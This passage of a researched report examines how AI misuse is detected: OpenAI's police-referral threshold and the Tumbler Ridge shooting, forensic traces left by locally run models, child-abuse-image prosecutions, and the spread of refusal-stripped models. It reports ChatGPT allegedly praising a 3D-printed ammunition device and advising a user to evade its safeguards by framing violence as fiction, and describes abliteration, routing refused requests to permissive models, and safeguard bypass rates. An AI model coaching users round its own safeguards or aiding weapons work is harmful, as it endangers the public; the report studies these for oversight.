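Company policy determines whether most other cases reach the authorities. In 2025 OpenAI said its reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. OpenAI has since explained that, after the ordinary review, it more thoroughly investigates a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm. Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm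 to others.

The word "credible" excludes a novelist or a man venting about his boss, and "imminent" can also exclude someone who is serious but doesn't plan to act for months.

The staff who apply this standard may also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

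Anthropic also voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks in late 2026, one from a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company has published no threshold for either decision.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

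OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI on February 26, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

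Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who come back, but it didn't detect her. The company found the second account only after the authorities released her name, and then shared the account with the police.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and lowered its threshold for referrals. Its reviewers could now refer an account even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

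O'Leary dates some of these changes to "several months" before the letter, which may put them before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have gone back and applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's account would have met them. The letter doesn't mention any such review.

Detection worked for the first account. OpenAI's software picked out one future killer from hundreds of millions of users, eight months in advance, and referred the account to people who could act. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference at that point. O'Leary doesn't disclose how long Van Rootselaar had been having such conversations before the system flagged them.

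The failure in June was one of judgement, though it may not have been the reviewers' fault. Their threshold required signs of imminent planning, and an attack eight months away might not have produced any. Most people whose conversations alarm a reviewer never attack anyone, and OpenAI has not revealed how many similar accounts it banned that month, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Van Rootselaar's stood out. OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the account has some value, but designing a threshold that catches a known case is much easier than designing one that does so without sending the police to hundreds of harmless people.

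Then OpenAI failed to link the two accounts. This may have been the most serious mistake, because after the ban, anyone who looked at the second account would have seen a new user, without the history that made the first account alarming. If a provider bans someone dangerous, tells nobody, and can't recognise them when they return, it may end up knowing less about them than if it had left the account open and watched it.

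The second account may also involve an ordinary detection failure. OpenAI learned of the account from a name in the news, so apparently its systems had not flagged the conversations, or no one had acted on the flags. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system for recognising repeat offenders and to reassess the sensitivity of the automated detectors periodically.

Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have saved anyone. The police would have received an American company's account of some disturbing conversations, and would have had to find grounds to intervene and a way to keep watching for eight months. The referral might also have been slow to reach them. O'Leary promised to establish direct points of contact with Canadian police, which suggests that OpenAI didn't have them before.

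### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge last spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California, where it is based, arguing that its silence was negligent. Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more suits in early September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province has since sued OpenAI too.

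Two weeks after Eby's remarks, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, describes the company's argument that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The argument also suggests whom OpenAI might blame at trial. Other institutions had opportunities to notice Van Rootselaar, and a jury might have to decide how much a call from OpenAI would have changed what they did.

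On December 3 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the release date as December 8. The parts about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The logs could help answer questions that O'Leary's letter leaves open, such as what information the reviewers had in June and what Van Rootselaar wrote after the ban.

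Some of the conversations had already leaked. The magazine Mother Jones reported in the autumn, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and later suggested improvements. It also reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If so, the model failed to refuse, which is a different problem from the company's failure to warn.

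OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act as a reason to keep the logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding concerns one company's argument on one motion, and other courts may disagree. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, companies like OpenAI would have one less legal reason to hesitate before reporting a threat, and users would lose one of the protections for what they type. A firm ruling that the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT might also cast doubt on whether the law on reporting child sexual exploitation does, because that law defines the companies it covers in terms borrowed from the Act.

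OpenAI faces similar claims elsewhere. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued the company over two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. Within two weeks OpenAI had also received a subpoena from several states investigating harm to its users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the two people to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. None of these proceedings has yet settled whether an AI company owes a duty to strangers its users might attack.

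### What happened after OpenAI told the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It received only 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year, so at least in urgent cases, OpenAI seems to contact the police more often than they contact OpenAI.

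OpenAI reports to the CyberTipline at about 300 times this rate. The legal duty to report and the duplicate reports probably explain part of the gap. The tasks also differ, because software can match an image to a known file in a fraction of a second, while a reviewer has to judge whether an angry user means what they type.

OpenAI has released no referral count for any earlier quarter, so we can't tell whether the looser threshold has produced more referrals. It also hasn't said which countries the referrals went to or how many led to an arrest. It claims the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it linked to news reports of two cases as evidence. One, a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, may be that of Darren Zhou, the man who threatened his ex-girlfriend.

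Zhou's case shows how long a referral can take to reach local police. Zhou began confiding in ChatGPT about the breakup in March 2026. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, says he told it that month that he would kill the woman before the month was over. Federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages in May, after that deadline had passed. The date of OpenAI's call to the FBI isn't public, so either OpenAI or the FBI could have caused the delay.

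Once police had the information, they checked on the woman and arrested Zhou the same month. The Chinese news report *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the officer who read the messages Zhou had sent to ChatGPT saw signs of rehearsal and planning in them, not just venting.

The referral ended a campaign of harassment, but it is harder to judge whether it prevented a murder. Zhou had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. The three charges carried up to 25 years in prison, and prosecutors accepted a deal with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record. They might have been less lenient if they had thought the woman was about to die, though plea deals happen for many reasons.

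The other case OpenAI cited comes from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Over two months, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. It is unclear from Rijo's account whether he was serious, so the referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail.

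In both cases the police received only what the user had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The farmer's lawyer has objected to this, and he has a point. A threat reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested a role-playing game, or had spent an hour agreeing with the man. OpenAI may have a privacy reason for leaving out the replies, but its own reviewers use them, among other context, to decide whether a threat is credible.

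OpenAI has promised to publish a report on community safety every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the number of referred users who had a weapon, a history of threats or a victim who was already afraid when the police reached them, but OpenAI would need to get that information from the police.

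## What traces does misuse of a locally run model leave?

OpenAI can refer a user to the police because it receives the user's conversations. When a model runs locally, no provider receives or logs the conversations. But the user's computer may hold the model, the conversations and copies of any documents the user gave the model. Other companies may have a record of the download.

Police in the United States can get these traces in several ways, but few of them help until there is a suspect:

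| Trace | Who has it | How police can usually get it | Use before there is a suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download record | The site that supplied the model and, in less detail, the user's internet provider | A subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the record | Slight, unless the model is rare |
| Model files and settings | The user | A search warrant for the device, or the owner's consent | None |
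| Saved chats and uploaded documents | The user, and any company that stores the user's backups | A search warrant, or the owner's consent | None |
| Prompts stored in generated images | The user, and anyone who receives the original file | A search warrant or consent; a recipient can also volunteer the file | Some, if the image circulates |
| Memory contents | The user, while the device is running | A search warrant or consent, and a quick seizure | None |

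The rules are looser at work, where a company can usually examine a computer it owns without a warrant.

### Download records

Downloading a locally run model is often the only step that involves an outside company. Hugging Face, the best-known library of open-weight models, can log the IP address that requested a file, and it knows the account if the user had to sign in. The user's internet provider may be able to tell that the user received eight gigabytes from Hugging Face, which suggests a model download, but encryption hides which file it was.

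Police could try something like a keyword warrant, asking a site to identify everyone who downloaded a particular model. For a popular general-purpose model, this would produce an enormous list of programmers, students and hobbyists. A request about an obscure add-on with one illegal use would be far more selective. Even then, the list would show only who had the tool, and would leave out anyone who copied the file from a friend.

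The user's computer may have its own download history. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) found in *LangurTrace* that LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, stores the web address and digital fingerprint of each model it downloads. It keeps this list separately from the models, so an entry can remain after the model is deleted. An investigator can use the address to download the same file and find out what it does. Developers adapt many models for particular purposes, so the choice of model may suggest what the user wanted, but a general-purpose model suggests little more than an installed web browser would.

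### What forensic studies have recovered

Forensic research on programs that run models locally is recent and sparse. Three teams have published or drafted studies, and each presents its work as the first of its kind.

Jeong and colleagues tested six Windows programs in versions from spring 2025. They downloaded models, held conversations and uploaded files, then deleted half of everything with the programs' own delete functions. They recovered all the material they hadn't deleted. The results for deleted material varied widely:

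- Five of the programs could download models. In four of them, the researchers recovered the download record of every deleted model, and in the fifth they recovered none.
- Five programs stored chats. The researchers recovered all 50 deleted chats from one, 29 of 50 from another and none from the other three.
- They tested deleted uploads in three programs, recovering all 50 files from two of them and none from the third.

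The successes were mostly unintended by-products of how the programs work. One program's technical log was so detailed that it included the text of conversations. Another program periodically backed up its main file, so a deleted chat survived if a backup had included it. A software update could remove these traces or create new ones. The researchers didn't examine the computer's memory or the older copies of files that Windows sometimes keeps, so a police laboratory might recover more than they did.

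In the study mentioned earlier, which recovered whole test conversations, Murtuza ran the same ten prompts through three programs on both Windows and Linux and compared copies of the disk from before and after. LM Studio names each conversation file after the time the conversation began, to the millisecond, so an examiner can compare it with the time of a phone call, a login or a purchase. This could help establish who was at the keyboard, which was in question in the McGuire and Anthony trials.

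LM Studio can also keep the text of documents that a user loads into a conversation, even after the user deletes the originals. If an engineer copied a rival's confidential designs and asked a model to summarise them, their text might still be on the engineer's laptop.

Ollama's history file, by contrast, contains only what the user typed into its command line, not the replies, which can show what the user knew. An investigator could put the same question to the same model, but language models often answer differently each time, so the new reply wouldn't prove what the original was.

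The two studies disagree on how easily deleted conversation files can be recovered. Murtuza considers those from one of the programs "highly recoverable" from the unused parts of a disk. Jeong and colleagues recovered none of 50 from the same program, though they didn't use the specialised techniques Murtuza has in mind. Neither study shows how often a police examiner would succeed.

The recovery rates of 100% come from a handful of scripted prompts on clean test machines, so they show where a program stores its records but not how often police find them. Murtuza assumes that the investigator has lawful access to the whole device and that the owner has not encrypted the disk. Many phones and laptops now encrypt their storage by default, so police may need the owner's password before any of these findings apply.

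### Conversations that remain in memory

A computer's working memory can hold a conversation that was never saved to disk. A model needs the earlier part of a conversation to continue it, so the program that runs the model keeps that part in memory as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. When the user deletes the chat, the program stops using that memory but may not overwrite it immediately.

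In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues recovered conversations with local models from the memory of Android phones. They first examined an app that its makers advertise as privacy-focused. It left no record of chats in the phone's storage, but the researchers found their own prompts in its memory. They then tested ten apps with three models. They recovered all the text within the context window (the amount of conversation a model can take into account at once) and, on average, about a third of the older text beyond it.

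The method requires the app to still be running when investigators obtain the phone. It might therefore work when officers arrest someone who is using the phone, but probably not when they find it in a drawer a month later.

Xu and colleagues also load the recovered material into a working copy of the model, so that an investigator can question it about the earlier conversation. They suggest that its answers could serve as credible evidence, but this seems doubtful because the answers are new text, and a language model can invent details. The answers may give an investigator ideas about where to look, but a court would be safer relying on the recovered tokens, which record what the suspect and the model wrote.

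### Prompts inside pictures

People who generate images at home often run Stable Diffusion, an open-weight text-to-image model, through a separate graphical program. Some popular programs of this kind save the prompt in the image file by default, along with the settings and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point. The text isn't visible in the picture, but ordinary software can read it. An examiner with the same model could in principle use this information to produce almost the same picture again, which would be strong evidence of its origin.

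Anyone who receives the original image file also receives the prompt hidden in it. But many social media sites remove this hidden text from uploads, so investigators are more likely to find it on a seized computer than in a picture circulating online.

### Open-weight models on someone else's computer

The largest open-weight models won't fit on most home computers, so many people use them on a company's hardware. What the company can see depends on the service it sells.

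Like OpenAI or Anthropic, a company that sells access to a model it runs itself could use classifiers and investigate accounts, but it might be a small business with no one assigned to do either. The model's developer doesn't see any of this use.

If a company rents out a computer and the customer installs the model, the company knows the account, the payment details, the connecting IP address, the kind of processors and how many hours they ran, but it doesn't ordinarily see the prompts. It can tell very little about the customer's purpose from hardware use. A customer who keeps eight graphics processors busy all night might be generating illegal images, rendering an animated film or training software to recognise tumours.

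A company that rents out computers can still help police a lot once they know which computer to ask about. If someone uses a rented computer to attack a hospital's network, the hospital's logs may contain that computer's IP address, and the rental company can look up who was paying for the computer. With a warrant, police may also be able to get a copy of its disk, if the company hasn't already cleared it for another customer. But this only helps after an attack, because nothing in the company's ordinary records would have shown that the hospital was a target.

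Jeong and colleagues found that several of the desktop programs they tested for running local models can also connect to hosted models such as ChatGPT, using an API key that the user enters. The conversation then looks local, and the main copy is on the user's computer, but every prompt has gone to a provider. An investigator who finds the key can take it to the provider and ask for any records it still holds.

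### How police found Steven Anderegg

The best-documented American prosecution involving a locally run model began when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported an Instagram user's private messages to the CyberTipline. In October 2023, the user had sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a 15-year-old boy. Meta noted that the material appeared to be computer-generated.

The Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024) describes what happened next. Investigators in Wisconsin received two reports about the account in November and obtained its contents with a warrant. In the messages, the user explained to the boy how he made images by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion. He had also told others that he had "tons" of similar images on Telegram. Information from Instagram led investigators to an internet connection in the name of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer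 in the town of Holmen.

Investigators searched Anderegg's home in February 2024. On his personal laptop they found Stable Diffusion, a program for operating it, add-ons made by other users for generating genitalia, and more than 13,000 AI-generated images. According to the brief, hundreds and possibly thousands of these were sexual images of young children. Investigators also found evidence of the prompts, including "negative" prompts, which specify what the model should leave out. Anderegg had allegedly used these to exclude adults from the images.

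Someone might install Stable Diffusion for many reasons, and the add-ons could also produce legal pornography of adults, but the negative prompts told the model to exclude adults, which is much harder to explain innocently. The laptop therefore held the best evidence of intent, though the police had no reason to look at it until Meta reported the messages.

Prosecutors also wrote, when they asked the judge to keep Anderegg in custody, that he was "only caught because Instagram detected and reported" what he had sent on a single day. They warned that end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, would probably have hidden even that. Because they were arguing against his release, they had a reason to emphasise how easily he could offend again undetected. But their account of how they found him matches the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing,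 Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* and the later appeal ruling.

Police had searched the same house in 2020, after someone using its internet connection tried to download known abuse files from other users' computers, but no charges followed. That lead also came from an exchange of files with other people. The 2024 investigation uncovered a separate allegation that Anderegg had sexually assaulted a child under 13, for which the state of Wisconsin charged him.

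### The ruling on private possession

A federal grand jury indicted Anderegg in May 2024 on four counts: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, possessing them, and sending obscene material to a minor. He challenged the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia*, where the US Supreme Court held in 1969 that states can't punish people merely for having obscene material at home. The Independent reports that he also claimed a right to produce such material at home. Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three.

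The government appealed and lost on August 25, 2026. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court had made an exception to *Stanley* for images of real children, to protect the victims. In 2002, the Court declined to extend that exception to images made without real children. The government conceded that the images in Anderegg's charges showed no actual child.

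The government argued that abusers could use such images to groom children, that the images could encourage abuse, and that investigators increasingly struggle to tell them from photographs. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected these arguments. In a separate opinion, which appears in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Lee and one colleague said that lower courts would benefit from new guidance now that the technology has changed so much.

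The ruling left the other three charges in place, including production, so it didn't legalize generating these images at home. It concerns possession by one defendant and binds federal courts only in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. Still, it makes the visible acts matter more in law as well as in practice. If police in those states learn only that someone has such images at home, a prosecutor may have to show that the person made or shared them.

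The case also shows that a download record can be useful evidence even when it didn't help identify the suspect. The possession law required a link with interstate commerce, and prosecutors planned to establish it partly by proving that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet.

### Later prosecutions

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography*, Anthaney O'Connor, of Anchorage, Alaska, contacted police in August 2024 to report an airman's sexual interest in children. As evidence, he gave them text messages between the two men. Alaska Native News reports that he and the airman had discussed viewing abuse material together in these messages, and that police sought a full search. O'Connor was sentenced to 5.8 years in prison for receiving abuse material and creating AI-generated images of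 abuse.

James Strahler, of Ohio, who received a 15-year prison sentence, left much more visible traces. 404 Media reports that he posted more than 700 images, some showing real victims, to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He also threatened numerous people with violence. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone.

In February 2026, another Ohio man, Cody Prater, went on trial for receiving and possessing both abuse videos of real children and AI-generated images. The jury convicted him on all four counts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Repeat sex offender convicted at trial of child pornography crimes*). The Justice Department says evidence at the trial showed that he had used a text-to-image program.

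It isn't clear that any of these three men ran a model on his own computer, so their cases are weaker evidence about local models than Anderegg's. O'Connor's case is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that misuse always comes to light through prompts or attempts to distribute images. He gave himself away in a conversation that he volunteered while trying to get someone else into trouble.

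### Does detection move from the prompt to the act?

Successful prosecutions don't show how often misuse of a locally run model is caught. If no company sees the prompts, every case that reaches court must have started from some other evidence. Anderegg's case fits the idea that detection shifts to what the person does next, but a list of successful prosecutions would fit that idea even if most offenders were never caught.

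It is also slightly misleading to say that detection "moves". Victims, shopkeepers and network administrators don't become more observant when someone switches to a local model. The switch removes one opportunity for detection and leaves the others as they were. How much that matters depends on the crime:

| Crime | What someone else may notice first | Chance to prevent harm at that point |
|---|---|---|
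| Sharing abuse images | A platform recognises a file or a recipient reports it | Too late for what the person has sent, but police can stop further sharing |
| Fraud by message | A recipient, a bank or the messaging company becomes suspicious | Often good, since many recipients don't pay |
| Breaking into a network | Software or staff notice unusual logins | Sometimes good, but an intruder may need only hours |
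| Making a bomb | A seller questions an unusual purchase | Good, if the seller reports it |
| Poisoning with a household product | The victim becomes ill | Poor |
| Generating abuse images and keeping them | Usually nothing | None, unless police search the device for another reason |

Sharing abuse images is the strongest example for the theory, because large platforms have automated the detection of these images. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, notes that one of Google's matching systems sometimes sends a report without any human review. Few other crimes have comparable automated detection. For example, no system checks what every buyer of weedkiller intends to do with it, and a shop assistant who sells a single bottle has nothing suspicious to report.

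Even for images, detection depends on whether the platform can examine what people send. Hash matching won't catch a newly generated picture, so the platform needs a classifier or a complaint from the recipient. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the platform can't scan them on its servers, and the recipient may be the only person besides the sender who sees the image. A 15-year-old who receives one may be too frightened or embarrassed to tell anyone.

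Scams and phishing leave more evidence for outsiders because they usually require contact with many people. A fraudster who writes to 10,000 strangers has 10,000 possible witnesses, who can report the messages whichever model wrote them. But if the fraudster spends months targeting one lonely person, the only likely witness is the victim, who may not want to believe it is a scam.

The crimes that worry people most are often harder to notice in time. A person who plans to attack a relative with a kitchen knife, or strangers with a car, may already own everything they need. Many attackers tell a friend, make threats or behave oddly beforehand, but a person can carry out such a plan without doing any of these things.

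Trusted insiders are a different problem because their preparations look like their normal work. Murtuza gives the example of an employee who uses a local model on a company computer to work through confidential documents before taking them out of the building. The employee is allowed to open the files, and the model sends nothing over the network. The company may not learn of the theft until a competitor releases a similar product, though the computer might then show which documents the model had processed. Similarly, a scientist at a well-equipped laboratory could order dangerous materials without surprising a supplier that has sold them to the laboratory for years.

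## How much visibility is lost when misuse moves offline?

Moving from a hosted chatbot to a locally run model affects the five detection tasks unevenly. It makes it much harder to notice misuse and stop it in time, but it may barely affect a later prosecution if police get the computer.

| | Search engine | Hosted chatbot | Locally run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing misuse | Weak, because a few words rarely reveal a purpose | Fairly good for blatant or repeated misuse, though no provider publishes a detection rate | Normally nobody can |
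| Identifying the person | Usually possible from an account or IP address | Usually possible, unless the person uses a reseller or a stolen key | Only after other evidence leads police to the device |
| Intervening in time | Rare | Possible, but weeks or months may pass first | Only if someone notices what the person does |
| Proving it later | Good, if police can show who was typing | Often very good, because the chat may reveal a motive | Good, if the chat survives and police can unlock the device |
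| Measuring the total | Poor, because most alarming searches are innocent | Partial, because a provider can count only what it flags | Almost impossible |

The loss of visibility depends on how much misuse hosted providers catch, which is much less than they receive. If OpenAI would not have noticed someone planning a poisoning, that person's switch to a model run on a laptop doesn't reduce the chance of stopping it.

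### A simple model of lost interventions

A rough estimate of the loss multiplies four numbers:

Interventions lost = number of misusers × share who move offline × chance that a hosted provider would have noticed them × chance that this would have led to timely action

Timely action here means a ban, a warning or a police visit before the harm occurs. The two cases below are illustrative and use invented numbers.

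| Term | Low case | High case | What supports it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Number of misusers | 1,000 | 1,000 | A guess, chosen for easy arithmetic |
| Share who move offline | 0.2 | 0.8 | Evidence that some people move, but not how many |
| Chance of noticing | 0.3 | 0.8 | Published cases, but no detection rate |
| Chance of timely action | 0.1 | 0.5 | A handful of cases with mixed results |
| Interventions lost | 6 | 320 | |

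The high estimate is 53 times the low one, although both assume the same number of misusers. The rate of timely action differs between them by a factor of five, the share of misusers who move offline by a factor of four, and the rate of noticing misuse by a factor of a little under three. Researchers could therefore narrow the range more by finding out what happens after a provider flags someone than by counting downloads of open-weight models.

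The cases described earlier don't establish how likely timely action is. OpenAI's warning about Darren Zhou reached local police only after his stated deadline had passed. Its ban on Jesse Van Rootselaar counts as timely action under this definition but didn't prevent the harm. If only actions that stop the harm count, a probability of 0.5 seems too high.

The model should include only people who would otherwise have used a hosted chatbot, because someone who would otherwise have gone to a library was never visible to OpenAI.

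It also treats the people who move offline as typical misusers, which they probably aren't. Suppose a provider would notice 40% of 800 careless misusers and 5% of 200 careful ones, or 33% overall. Suppose also that half of the cases it notices would lead to timely action. If 200 misusers chosen at random move offline, the provider loses about 33 interventions. If the 200 careful ones move instead, it loses only five, because it would have missed nearly all of them.

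### Are misusers moving?

Models that don't refuse have become much easier to get. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. A free tool called Heretic does this automatically from two lines of instructions, in as little as a few minutes.

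This tenfold increase is in the supply of models with their refusals removed, and part of it probably reflects how little work each new one now takes. One hobbyist can modify every popular release and publish the results in several sizes, whether or not anybody uses them for a crime.

The modified models mostly work as advertised. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested a selection of them on requests for help with things like election disinformation and crime. They complied with 74.1% of requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. Some with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) were as compliant as versions with 70 billion, so a person doesn't need a powerful computer to avoid refusals. More than half of the modified models came in a file format designed for home hardware.

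Sokhansanj found 8,608 collections of model files on Hugging Face, using search terms that included "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as "abliterated". Because that search covered a much broader group than the May 2026 figure of 6,000, the difference between the two doesn't show a decline.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, because Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of people behind them. One person may download the same model every day onto a newly rented cloud computer, while a company may download it once and serve it to thousands of customers. Even an accurate count of people would include security researchers, police officers simulating attacks, adults making legal pornography, and novelists whose requests other models refuse. Misusers could be a tiny share of the total, as with searches for untraceable poisons.

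There is little direct evidence of misuse. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. The researchers learned of this only because the person told the chat room, and the claim may have been a boast. The model may also have been running on a company's servers.

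Security companies that monitor criminal forums see plenty of interest in self-hosted models, which are open-weight models that users run on hardware they control. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes criminals at every skill level exploring them to avoid moderation and account bans. But Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* calls the trend "aspirational but limited". Flashpoint, another security company, collected more than 22 million illicit posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime in the first half of 2026. That figure measures only how much people post, and advertisers have good reason to post often.

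In *Dark AI*, the Russian security company BI.ZONE found that more than 77% of over 7,400 AI-related posts on criminal forums concerned ways around the restrictions on public AI models. The company linked a spike in these discussions to the releases of Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all hosted models. If most of these criminals had already switched to models without refusals, they would have little reason to discuss how to get around refusals. The forums may over-represent beginners, though, since Check Point notes that skilled criminals leave far fewer traces there.

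### Using both kinds of model

The share of users who move offline is also hard to define, because one person can use a hosted model for some tasks and a local model for others. Anthropic describes a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radars and attacking air defences. The software went through 12 versions, and partway through, the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't explain what that model was for, but this setup would let someone build a tool with Claude and then use it on secret data that Anthropic never sees.

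A team of Russian freelancers also planned to split the work between a hosted model and local ones. They used Claude Code to develop a swarm of attack drones, each carrying a small language model that would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. Anthropic could see them writing the software, but it would not be able to see a drone choosing a target.

Splitting the work between models can also keep the most incriminating requests away from a hosted provider. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic malware, then used a more capable model with its safeguards intact to turn that malware into ransomware. A provider that saw only the second stage would have less evidence of misuse.

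The platform behind the chikungunya grant application automated this kind of sorting. Its developers first routed requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and later sent biology questions to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. These requests didn't necessarily go offline. If another company hosted the more permissive models, it may have been able to see the requests that no longer reached Anthropic.

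### Why many offenders stay with hosted models

A hosted chatbot works on a phone, needs no installation and is usually better than anything the user could run at home. Many offenders also don't seem to expect anyone to look at their chats, including Ryan Schaefer, the student who damaged 17 cars.

More capable criminals use hosted models too. Anthropic's study covered 832 hackers it found on its own service. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research on one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

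Some people will go to great lengths to use a better hosted model, even though open-weight models are free. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released.

Stolen access keys make hosted models even more attractive to criminals, who get free computing power and some of the secrecy of a local model without its weaker answers.

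These examples come largely from hosted services, so they can't show what proportion of offenders use those services. They do show that some offenders still use hosted services even though free, private alternatives exist.

### The capability gap

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores on a general index on December 3. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

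Other estimates are mostly longer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average gap of 4 months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on the kinds of question that appear in public tests, so the estimate from private tests may be closer to what users experience.

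The most recent estimate, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testers at CAISI, found a smaller gap for hacking than for general ability. The open-weight model was similar overall to a closed model released six months before it, but in hacking it matched one released only four months before it.

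The gap of a few months between hosted and locally run models matters only for tasks that need the newest models. A two-year-old model may be good enough for the household poison question, in which case the gap gives a would-be poisoner no reason to stay with a hosted service.

Misuse for more difficult crimes moves offline later because open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had strong abilities of the same kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

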